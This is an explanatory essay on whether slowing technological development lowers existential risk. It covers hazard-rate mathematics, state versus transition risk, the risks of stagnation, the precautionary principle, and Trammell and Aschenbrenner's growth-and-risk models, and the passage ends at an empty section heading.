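# Does slower technological development make a civilisation safer? Comparing interventions with what would happen without them

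## What do "slower" and "safer" mean here?

A technology can protect people, endanger them, or do both. Since the 1970s, scientists, philosophers and economists have argued over whether a civilisation that fears the dangers should develop its technology more slowly. The most serious form of the argument concerns existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ordinary disasters, even very large ones, fall outside this definition. The Australian economist and politician Andrew Leigh distinguished the two in a lecture on the Australian Treasury's site, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), on the grounds that people rebuild after a depression or a war, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do so.

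Slowing down is sometimes the cautious choice, but people use the term for at least four different policies, and by "safer" they may mean either of two outcomes. A policy can achieve one of those outcomes and work against the other.

### Four ways of slowing down

In a general slowdown, all technologies arrive later, but along the same path. If vaccines would have come before the tools for engineering pathogens, they still do, but both come later. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies the reverse case, faster movement along a fixed path, and stresses that this is a special case because governments can often speed up or delay particular technologies in isolation. A long depression that cut research funding in every field would come fairly close to a general slowdown. Few people propose a general slowdown as a policy, but theorists use the idea to separate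 the effect of speed from the effect of changing which technologies a civilisation has.

Stagnation means that a civilisation keeps its existing technologies but never develops new ones. Unlike even a very severe slowdown, which only delays technologies, it means that some never arrive. Those may include the worst weapons as well as the defences against weapons that already exist.

Most concrete proposals are for selective delay, in which one technology arrives later while the others keep their pace. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asks what would happen if superintelligent AI came later while synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology went on developing. The answer depends partly on protective technologies, which lower the risk from other technologies or from nature, such as vaccines and systems for detecting new diseases early. A dangerous technology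 may also be protective. McAleese argues against delay because a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help prevent engineered plagues and deflect asteroids, and delay would postpone those benefits. People can also use delay to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones, a strategy known as differential technology development.

A fourth policy limits the use of a technology but not its development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this with two quantities. The level of technology, A, sets the most that a society could consume. A policy choice, x, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that maximum it does consume, so actual consumption is A multiplied by x. A value of x below 1 can represent a ban on adopting a risky production process, or resources devoted to services such as pandemic detection, while A keeps growing.

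The economist Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares proposals for pacing AI, including a pause during which a company stops improving its models and uses all its computing power to serve customers. This is the opposite of a ban on adoption, because use expands while development halts. A newspaper might describe both as "slowing AI", but they act on different dangers and fail in different ways. A limit on use leaves the knowledge in place, so the limit is easy to lift if it proves mistaken, but also easy to break.

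### Two meanings of "safer"

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. "Safer" can mean that this rate is lower this year than it would otherwise be, or that a catastrophe is less likely ever to happen. Somebody who cares mainly about the next decade may reasonably want the lower rate, but a civilisation's long-term survival depends on the total risk over all time.

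A short formula connects them. Add up the hazard rate over time and the result is the cumulative risk, X. In symbols, if δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, then X is the integral of δ(t) over the period in question. The probability of survival through that period is

S = e^(−X)

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−X). The exponential appears because a civilisation can perish only once. In each short interval the hazard removes a small fraction of the probability that still remains, so later hazards act on an ever smaller remainder.

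Hardly anyone would notice a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year within a lifetime, but it makes catastrophe almost certain over ten thousand years, roughly the time since farming began. Over a century, X is 0.1 and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, slightly less than the 10% that simple addition would give. Over a thousand years, X is 1 and the probability is about 63%. Over ten thousand years, X is 10 and the chance of survival is roughly 1 in 22,000.

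X can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of catastrophe during a full-speed AI takeoff is 75%. The corresponding X is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

The conversion also works in reverse. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the odds of existential catastrophe over the coming century at 1 in 6, an estimate that Leigh repeats in the Australian Treasury lecture. That corresponds to an X of about 0.18, or an average hazard rate of 0.18% a year. For natural catastrophes alone, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the rate below 1 in 870,000 a year. If both figures are right, human activity has raised the yearly risk to more than 1,500 times the natural rate. The natural estimate is more trustworthy because it draws on the long record of past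 catastrophes and of how long other mammal species survive, whereas Ord's is a considered personal judgement about dangers with almost no record. Because the natural risk is so much smaller, economists in this field usually leave it aside and use "the probability of survival" to mean the probability of escaping a human-made catastrophe.

A civilisation can be safer in a given year but less safe overall, as two hypothetical cases show. The faster civilisation faces a hazard rate of 0.2% a year for fifty years, then develops defences that bring the rate close to zero, so its X is 0.1. The slower one faces only 0.1% a year but needs two hundred years to develop the same defences, so its X is 0.2. The slower civilisation is safer in each of the first fifty years, but its total probability of catastrophe is about 18%, against 9.5% for the faster one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of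 Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which faster growth brings larger annual risks but fewer years of exposure to them. If the slower civilisation had needed only eighty years, its X would have been 0.08 and its total risk would have been lower than the faster one's.

Both of these civilisations eventually become safe, but whether ours will is disputed. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, the philosopher Derek Parfit and Ord. They also report the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, X grows without limit and catastrophe is certain sooner or later, whatever the speed of progress, so policy could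 change little except the date. A choice made today can alter the probability that a catastrophe ever happens only if the rate falls fast enough for X to stay finite.

Leigh proposes that economists ask how every frontier technology affects the hazard rate. This is a useful addition to the usual questions about productivity and cost, but the answer settles very little if it covers only the years just after the technology appears.

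### State risk and transition risk

Dangers also differ in how they depend on time, a distinction Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk builds up for as long as a civilisation stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from developing or introducing a new technology.

Nuclear arsenals carry state risk. The longer the missiles stand ready, the greater the total chance that a crisis or a false alarm will set them off. Natural dangers also carry state risk. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029.

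The Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the United States set off a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, illustrates transition risk. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). The explosion did not threaten humanity's survival, but its danger, like that of a transition risk, came from doing something for the first time before anyone fully understood it. A two-year delay would have made a difference if it had been spent finding the mistake, but the same bomb fired two years later on the same calculations would have produced just as large a blast.

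Gan counts state risk per month spent at a level of capability, and transition risk per unit of capability gained. Slower progress therefore adds state risk, because the same gains take more months, but leaves transition risk unchanged. A complete pause removes transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues, and the untried step still lies ahead when the pause ends. By this count, a delay reduces total risk only if people use it to make the present state or the coming step less dangerous. This depends on the assumption that the danger of a step is set by how far it goes and not by how fast. If haste itself causes accidents, a slower pace lowers transition risk directly.

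The EA Forum entry argues that most existential risk comes from moving to new states, because natural risks are typically state risks, human-made risks are typically transition risks, and the human-made part is much larger. This inference is shaky because human-made risks can also accumulate with time, as McAleese says the risk of nuclear war does. A single technology can also carry both types of risk. McAleese treats superintelligence as one spike of risk, after which either the catastrophe has happened or the new system prevents all later ones. Gan separately counts the danger of training a stronger model and the danger of having any capable model in operation month after month. On McAleese's account, waiting just before the spike adds little danger apart from the other risks that build up meanwhile, whereas on Gan's account waiting is itself dangerous once capable models exist.

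State risk can grow even when nothing new is invented, because capabilities spread from their first holders to others, a process called diffusion. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture describes how researchers ordered fragments of DNA and assembled horsepox, a close relative of the smallpox virus, in roughly six months for about US$100,000. Many more people may later be able to do what a few specialists can do today, without any further discovery. The simplest models leave out diffusion because they let the hazard rate depend only on the level of technology.

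### With and without the intervention

An intervention can be a treaty, a ban, a moratorium or a subsidy. Its counterfactual is what would have happened, or would happen, without it. Comparing the risk before an intervention with the risk afterwards can get even the direction of its effect wrong.

Comparing the hazard rate before and after a policy can mislead us about whether the policy reduced risk. Suppose governments agree to restrict a dangerous technique, and the hazard rate rises from 0.1% a year to 0.2% over the next ten years. If the technique would otherwise have spread and pushed the rate to 0.4%, the agreement halved the risk. A policy can also increase risk while the hazard rate falls. Suppose the rate drops from 0.2% to 0.1% after a ban on a branch of research. If that research would have produced vaccines that brought the rate down to 0.05%, the ban doubled the risk.

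The proper comparison is therefore between two whole futures, one with the intervention and one without. Leigh borrows a picture from Ord, who measures the value of an intervention as the area between two curves, which trace the value of humanity's future with and without it. The same picture works for danger. If we plot the hazard rate over time with and without the intervention, the area between the curves is the reduction in X, with area counted as negative wherever the intervention makes matters worse. The probability of survival is multiplied by e raised to the power of that reduction. An intervention that lowers X by 0.05 raises the chance of survival by about 5% of its previous value, for example from 80% to 84% or from 40% to 42%. Only one of the two futures can happen, so the curve for the other has to be estimated, and much of the disagreement over past and proposed restraints is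 about that estimate.

### How the dispute arose

Trammell and Aschenbrenner date the environmentalist case for slower development at least to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome on economic growth on a finite planet. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, applied the argument to particular technologies in the magazine *Wired*. He observed that nuclear bombs had needed governments and scarce materials but that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might not, and he wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Critics answered that prohibitions would fail and would harm the sick. Bostrom gave the field its central category in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which also recommended changing the order in which technologies arrive. Economists began to model the problem in the following decade. In 2016 Charles Jones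 published a model in which, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum post introducing a draft paper, reported that under moderate assumptions risk first rises with growth and then falls. He took this conclusion to a wider public in *Securing posterity*, published by Works in Progress, where he called stagnation the risky option and growth the route to safety. In 2023, calls for a pause in AI development revived the case for slowing down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that much of the growing economic literature on this trade-off uses static settings in which stagnation is perfectly safe, an assumption that fails if any risky technology already exists.

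## Is standing still safe?

A civilisation that already has dangerous technology does not become safe by declining to develop more. The argument has three premises: today's technology carries some risk of existential catastrophe, a civilisation that stagnates keeps that risk, and a hazard rate that stays above zero forever makes catastrophe certain eventually. If all three are true, restraint is not a zero-risk baseline, and it needs defending just as new technology does.

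The certainty follows from the survival formula, because X then grows without limit. The rate can vary, as long as it never drops below some fixed positive value.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the argument with a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been much lower then, but people would have to face the past century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisations and biotechnological hazards again. If the shock kept recurring, a catastrophe would presumably happen eventually. If each replay of the century carried, say, a 10% chance of catastrophe, the probability of surviving ten replays would be about 35%, and of surviving fifty about 0.5%.

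The example is a weaker argument against standing still than it looks. A world stuck in 1924 would never build a nuclear bomb. The people in the example relive the standoffs only because development starts again after each reset. The example is a better argument against the hope that losing technology would remove the dangers that come with later development. A world that stays where it is faces only the hazards of the technology it already has, so its safety depends heavily on how large those hazards are.

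### How large is the standing hazard?

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have already survived to limit how high the risk of extinction from natural dangers could plausibly be. If the extinction rate were high, such long survival would be unlikely. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. By the survival formula, it would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long if the extinction rate were ln(10) divided by 2,000,000, or about 1 in 870,000 a year. They conclude that the true rate is probably lower.

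This is the most optimistic of their bounds. It counts the survival of the genus as humanity's own, although most species in the genus died out. Counting only the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* gives 1 in 87,000. Rejecting only the rates that would have given us at most a one-in-a-million chance of surviving those 200,000 years raises the bound to 1 in 14,000. The highest rate they cite for mammals in the fossil record, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is above the 1-in-870,000 bound but well below the two more cautious ones.

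Humanity's long survival might be misleading evidence of low natural risk, because only survivors can observe their own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which a species must reach some further stage, such as language or science, before it can study its past. In most versions, the bounds on natural extinction risk changed by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that reached that stage would usually have reached it early, so they would observe a short history. A long record stops being evidence of low natural risk only if the stage takes a long and almost fixed time to reach, which they find implausible. Modern civilisation also depends on fragile systems that early humans did not have, such as power grids. The risk researcher Seth Baum warns that the bound ignores how natural threats might interact with such systems, as ÓhÉigeartaigh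 and Higgins (2025) report in *Extinction of the human species*.

The bound cannot cover nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, because our ancestors never faced them. Researchers mostly estimate these risks by asking people for their judgement. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record). The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%.

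Ten million deaths would be horrific, but more than 99% of humanity would survive. In a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, nuclear experts gave a median probability of 8% that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%. For extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 0.55% and 0.074%. Only 13 nuclear experts took part, so the second digit of their 0.55% deserves little weight. The experts' median was twice the superforecasters' for the catastrophe and seven times theirs for extinction. The institute suggests that the wider gap on extinction reflects disagreement about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and destroys harvests. Modellers disagree about it too. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team that expects more than five billion deaths from a war between Russia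 and the United States, and another that expects much less soot and milder effects. They doubt that nuclear war would cause extinction directly, though it would leave people far less able to cope with the next threat.

Pandemics show the same pattern, with frequent disasters and much rarer extinction. A model for the insurance industry, cited in *Pandemic risk*, puts the annual chance of influenza on the scale of the 1918 outbreak, which killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, at 0.5% to 1%. For natural pandemics, *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports estimates of a 0.05% chance of extinction before 2100, from a 2008 conference survey, and a 0.01% chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, from Ord.

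Estimates differ most for engineered pathogens. The conference survey gave a 2% chance that they would cause extinction before 2100, and Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from them at about 1 in 30 over a century. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction was 1% among biorisk experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gave a 0.3% annual chance of a much smaller event, a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

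Spread evenly over the years they cover, the main estimates look like this:

| Event | Source of the estimate | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic, 100,000 deaths | *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts | 0.3% |
| Influenza on the scale of 1918 | *Pandemic risk* | 0.5–1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | Williams and colleagues, experts / superforecasters | 0.24% / 0.05% |
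| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity | Forecasting Research Institute, experts / superforecasters | 0.11% / 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | Forecasting Research Institute, experts / superforecasters | 0.007% / 0.001% |
| Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | Ord, in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any natural cause | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | below 0.00012% |

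Ord's overall figure of 1 in 6 for the century, or 0.18% a year, is therefore a poor guide to the danger of standing still. As ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out, most of it comes from his 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, and most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and other man-made risks. Much of that danger comes from technology that did not exist when he wrote. Some of that technology may exist now, but a civilisation that stopped today would not face the danger from the rest. On these estimates, the danger of standing still is more likely to be some hundredths or thousandths of a per cent a year. The figures for man-made risks are estimates rather than measurements, and it would not be surprising if they were ten times too high or too low.

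### Would the hazard stay the same?

The danger facing a civilisation can rise or fall even if its technology stagnates. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a stagnant world would be unsustainable. If innovation had stopped a century ago, he argues, people would have had no good substitute for fossil fuels and would have kept burning them until they used them up or drastically changed the climate. He thinks our own position is precarious too, and compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. His reasoning implies that a stagnant world would probably decline or collapse, but it does not show that humanity would go extinct. MacAskill judges the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low.

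The hazard could also rise because existing capabilities spread. The experts who put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% raised it to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model, based partly on historical cases, to estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. The estimate rises from 0.15% to 1% if AI enables an extra tenth of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. Stopping further development would not remove such systems once they are in circulation.

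However, people can make old technology less dangerous without inventing anything. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the 1980s and has about 12,500 now. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that six policies together, including a secure crisis line between leaders and reviews of the safeguards against accidental launch, would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. But the experts saw only a 15% chance that governments would adopt either of those two measures. Halving the annual risk also only doubles the time a stagnant civilisation can expect to last. Catastrophe remains certain eventually unless the annual risk keeps falling towards zero.

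Safety research could in principle limit the total risk of standing still, even over an endless pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development during which researchers keep learning how to make existing systems safe. In its calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard to about 36% of its former level. If that pace continued for ever, each year would add only about a third as much risk as the year before, and the cumulative risk would be slightly less than one year's exposure at the starting rate. Such a pause is very different from strict stagnation, because it freezes one technology while protective knowledge grows. Nobody knows whether safety research could sustain such returns for even a few years.

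### Stagnation as a catastrophe in itself

Bostrom would object to permanent stagnation even if it were perfectly safe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he classed it as a type of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. He measured the loss against "technological maturity", in which people have close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Humanity might live comfortably at today's level for a million years without reaching it. If a mature civilisation could support vastly more good lives, stagnation would forfeit nearly all of the future's potential value. He also gave an argument that does not depend on his picture of a good future. Since we are unsure what is valuable, we should keep the ability to find out and to act on the answer, and a civilisation stuck at a low level has less of that ability.

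The case depends more on values than on facts about risk. It assumes that good lives add up, so a huge flourishing population is far better than a modest one, and that lives in the distant future count as much as present ones. Somebody who cares about the average quality of life will see a much smaller loss. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also report the criticism that Bostrom's idea of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human biological limits, and that most people would not share it. It is hard to argue that a million years of decent lives would be as complete a loss as extinction.

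Even people who accept Bostrom's values have little reason to fear a temporary pause, because a civilisation could still reach technological maturity afterwards. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

### Precaution against precaution

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related argument about the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires regulators to act against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier articles, Sunstein argued that this principle paralyses anyone who applies it consistently, because regulation creates risks too. A ban on genetically modified crops may prevent ecological damage but leave people malnourished.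 Long drug trials keep harmful medicines off the market but delay useful ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The principle therefore forbids the technology, the ban and every compromise between them. Sunstein thought it seemed to offer guidance only because people notice some risks, such as those of a new technology, and overlook others, such as patients dying before a drug is approved.

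Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacked a version of the principle that few careful people hold. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits it to cases where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, some options could end in an unacceptable disaster, and the gains forgone by avoiding those options matter little. In such cases, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds that the standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. If a regulator can ban a crop because it might conceivably cause harm, the same standard forbids the ban, because the ban might conceivably cause a famine. The regulator therefore has to demand better evidence until the standard favours one side. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle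 for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

These replies show that precaution can be coherent, but they do not make standing still a zero-risk baseline. If progress and permanent stagnation can both end in extinction, their worst cases are equally bad and Gardiner's rule gives no reason to prefer either. We can still use Steel's test to choose between them if the evidence of danger is stronger for one, but finding that out requires comparing the two risks. The precautionary case is much stronger when the restraint is temporary and the standing hazard is low.

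### What a short delay costs

A temporary halt adds a limited amount of risk. If all technology stands still and then resumes on the same path, X rises by the hazard rate multiplied by the length of the halt. Ten years of standing still would add about 0.07 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe at the nuclear experts' rate for extinction, and about 0.01 points at the superforecasters' rate. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics would add about a third of a percentage point, even if all of that risk came from existing technology. Whether a delay is worth the added risk depends on what it achieves, and that comparison needs a separate break-even rule.

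Some arguments against stagnation claim much more than these numbers support. With a standing hazard of a few thousandths of a per cent a year, each year of delay adds very little risk. Yet Aschenbrenner wrote in an early draft of the paper on growth and risk that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, concluded from the latest version that once danger exists, "time becomes the most expensive variable in the system".

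Standing still is more dangerous at some stages of development than at others. *Agreements Have a Clock* starts from the same 75% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed AI takeoff as Gan's example. In its model, half the cumulative risk is state risk, which comes from the mere existence of capable systems, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. If the state risk follows the same timing, it averages about 0.17 a month over those months. A one-month pause at that point would carry roughly a 16% chance of catastrophe if nobody used it to make the systems safer. These figures rest on assumptions chosen for a model, but they show how much the risk of waiting depends on where in its development a civilisation stops.

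A permanently stagnant civilisation might still survive for a very long time if the hazard is small. At the nuclear experts' rate, it would have an even chance of surviving for about 9,800 years, and at the superforecasters' rate for about 73,000. With Ord's pandemic figure, the period would be about 2,000 years. Somebody who cares about the next few centuries could reasonably accept any of these odds. The certainty of eventual catastrophe matters mainly to people who care about the very long run, and on Bostrom's reasoning they should also mind a temporary delay least.

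A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an EA Forum post, raised a harder problem for the case against stagnation. If present risk is low and the coming peak is very high, stopping before the peak might be better than crossing it. Suppose that crossing carried a 40% chance of catastrophe and led to perfect safety. A civilisation that stopped, and stayed at the nuclear experts' rate of risk, would be more likely to survive than one that crossed for roughly the first 7,000 years, and less likely after that.

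## When does faster progress lower the total risk?

A civilisation that does not stop before the peak still has some choice over how fast it crosses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main models address this case. In these models, technology keeps advancing and in time reaches every level, including the dangerous ones, so its speed determines how long people live with each danger. They conclude that faster progress usually lowers the total risk. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions that safety measures speed up along with everything else and that the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero.

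The paper has changed a good deal since Aschenbrenner's first draft. The December 2024 version has new models and a simulation, and the December 2025 and January 2026 versions state the conclusion more cautiously.

### Less time at each level

The simplest model has no policy, and all its risk is state risk, so the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. δ reflects everything that comes with that level, including dangers such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens and safeguards such as the means of detecting new diseases.

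The effect of faster progress is easier to see if we add up the risk level by level instead of year by year. Suppose a civilisation passes through three levels on its way to safety, with hazard rates of 0.05%, 0.2% and 0.01% a year, and spends fifty years at each. Its cumulative risk X is 0.13, which means a 12% chance of catastrophe. If it moves twice as fast, it faces the same dangers but spends only twenty-five years at each level, so X falls to 0.065 and the chance of catastrophe to about 6%.

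Real progress is gradual, so the sum becomes an integral over technology levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) / p(A) dA

Here p(A) is the pace of progress as technology passes level A, and the integral runs from today's level to infinity. Pace appears only in the denominator, so raising it over any range of levels reduces the risk from that range and does not change the risk from other levels. Doubling the pace for one year avoids one year's exposure at the current hazard rate, because the civilisation makes two years' worth of progress in that time.

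A lasting advance in technology can lower the total risk even when it raises the annual risk at first. Suppose a sudden advance takes the world from a level of technology with a hazard of 0.1% a year to one with 0.2%. The annual risk doubles, so people living through the change might easily conclude that it has made them less safe. But the world was heading for the more dangerous level anyway, and it has now skipped the years in between, along with their risk. On a graph of hazard against time, the advance removes a section of the curve and shifts the rest to the left. If technology instead jumps ahead for a while and then drops back to its old path, the world skips nothing and only spends some time at a different level. If that level is more dangerous, the total risk goes up.

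If X is infinite because the hazard never falls fast enough, a temporary acceleration removes only a finite amount and leaves X infinite. A permanent acceleration can make X finite. For example, if the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology, X is infinite when technology grows with the square root of time, but finite when it grows with the square of time, which gives the civilisation a chance of survival. So in this model faster progress can never raise the probability that a catastrophe eventually happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit Bostrom and Ord with making this point informally before them.

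### Why wealth might bring safety

The first model gives no reason to expect that the hazard will ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up in the hope that the trend will reverse is a gamble. The second model supplies a reason, and does so on a pessimistic assumption: new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people restrain its use. The hazard rate is

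hazard = d · A^α · x^β

where d is a constant that sets the overall scale and x is the share of possible consumption that society does not give up for safety. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the hazard responds to technology and to restraint.

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, while halving x divides it by four. If society does both at once, the hazard halves and consumption, which equals A multiplied by x, stays the same. This is possible because β is larger than α. Otherwise, a civilisation could keep advancing without becoming more dangerous only by becoming poorer, and consumption would eventually have to fall to nothing, which also counts as ruin in the model. β is also above 1 by assumption, so safety measures have diminishing returns. With β at 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption removes 19% of the unrestrained hazard,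 while lowering x from 0.2 to 0.1 removes only 3%.

An imaginary planner then chooses x at every moment to give people the highest expected welfare over time. The planner may discount future welfare so steeply that distant generations count for very little. At first, technology is primitive and people are poor. Extra consumption is worth a great deal to them and the future they might lose is worth comparatively little, so the planner gives up no consumption and the hazard grows with technology. Once people are rich enough, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner starts to sacrifice a growing share of consumption and the hazard begins to fall.

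Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops, and environmental economists later proposed the same shape for pollution. The mechanism is similar to the way a country puts up with smog while it industrialises, then pays for clean air when it can afford to.

Whether the fall is fast enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra pound to them. If γ is 1.5, doubling cuts that value to about 35% of what it was, and if γ is 0.5, to about 71%. In the model, a civilisation has a chance of surviving for ever only if γ is above 1.

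The threshold arises because the planner has to balance the benefit of raising consumption by 1% against the cost of letting the hazard rate rise by a given proportion. The benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption, and the cost is the hazard rate multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. If γ is above 1, the benefit falls towards zero as people grow richer, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. To keep the two sides equal, the hazard rate must also fall towards zero, and it does so exponentially, which keeps X finite. If γ is below 1, the benefit and the value of the future grow in step, so the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero.

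At exactly 1, the hazard rate does fall towards zero, but only in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow to leave any chance of surviving indefinitely. With the simulation's other values, the rate would in the long run be about 1 divided by the number of years elapsed. A civilisation that had reached its thousandth year would have a one-in-ten chance of reaching its ten-thousandth and, if it did, another one-in-ten chance of reaching its hundred-thousandth.

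Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic estimates that put γ above 1 and usually no higher than 2. Some of that evidence comes from how much people choose to work when their wages change. It is reasonable evidence about people at today's incomes, but the model applies the same value of γ to societies that might be hundreds of times richer than any yet observed.

When the model includes policy, acceleration can reduce risk in a second way. If people expect faster growth, they have a better future to protect, so the planner will accept stricter safety measures before any of the extra wealth arrives. A permanent 10% increase in technology also affects policy about as much as a 10% cut in the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Philosophers who want more spending on long-term safety usually argue for discounting the future less, but in this model growth would have a similar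 effect without anyone changing their values.

Aschenbrenner's earlier model produces a similar curve by a different mechanism. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* summarises it, a society that grows rich enough shifts its research from ordinary technology to safety technology. Aschenbrenner also found that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly runs into diminishing returns. The condition that β must exceed α plays much the same role in the later model.

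### What the simulation shows

The December 2024 version contains a simulation in which year 0 stands for 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 stands for the present. Technology grows at 2% a year, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, and γ is 1.5. In the simulation, the hazard today is about 0.1% a year, and the probability of surviving for ever from now is about 65%.

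Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology jumps ten years ahead. The only benefit is that the world avoids the risk it would have run during those ten years, which would have added about 0.011 to X. The chance of survival therefore rises by 1.1% of its previous value, or about 0.7 percentage points.

None of these numbers is a forecast. The 0.1% matches a figure in the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, and the paper sets the remaining values partly so that the hazard peaks around year 100, for clarity. The peak around 2050 is therefore an assumption rather than a result. The size of the gain also depends on the starting hazard. If today's hazard were 0.007% a year, the nuclear experts' figure for extinction, the same ten-year leap would raise the chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points.

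The formulas also imply a much longer period of danger than the phrase "time of perils" suggests. The hazard peaks at a little under 0.2% a year, then declines slowly, eventually halving about every 170 years. In 2250 it is still around 0.07%, roughly two thirds of today's rate. Less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative risk falls before the peak, and the rest is spread over the following centuries. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI mostly look 20 to 100 years ahead. The same question applies to the later simulation, because a smooth curve over four centuries describes the danger poorly if it comes mainly from a single technology that arrives within decades.

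The planner in the simulation also spends nothing on safety until about 2050, even while the danger is growing. The paper calls this feature potentially unappealing and attributes it to the shape of the hazard function where x is close to 1. According to the paper, a different shape there would produce some early safety spending without changing the long-run results. Still, this feature means we can't use the simulation to work out how much a sensible society would spend on safety now.

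A permanent slowdown can be fatal in this model even if progress never stops. Suppose technology stops growing exponentially and grows only in proportion to some power of time, t^k. Survival then requires

k > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1))

With the simulation's values, k has to be above 5. If technology advanced by the same absolute amount every year, k would be 1, wealth would rise too slowly to make people cautious in time, and catastrophe would be certain. But the threshold depends heavily on γ. If γ were 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold would fall from 5 to 3.

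### When safety does not keep up

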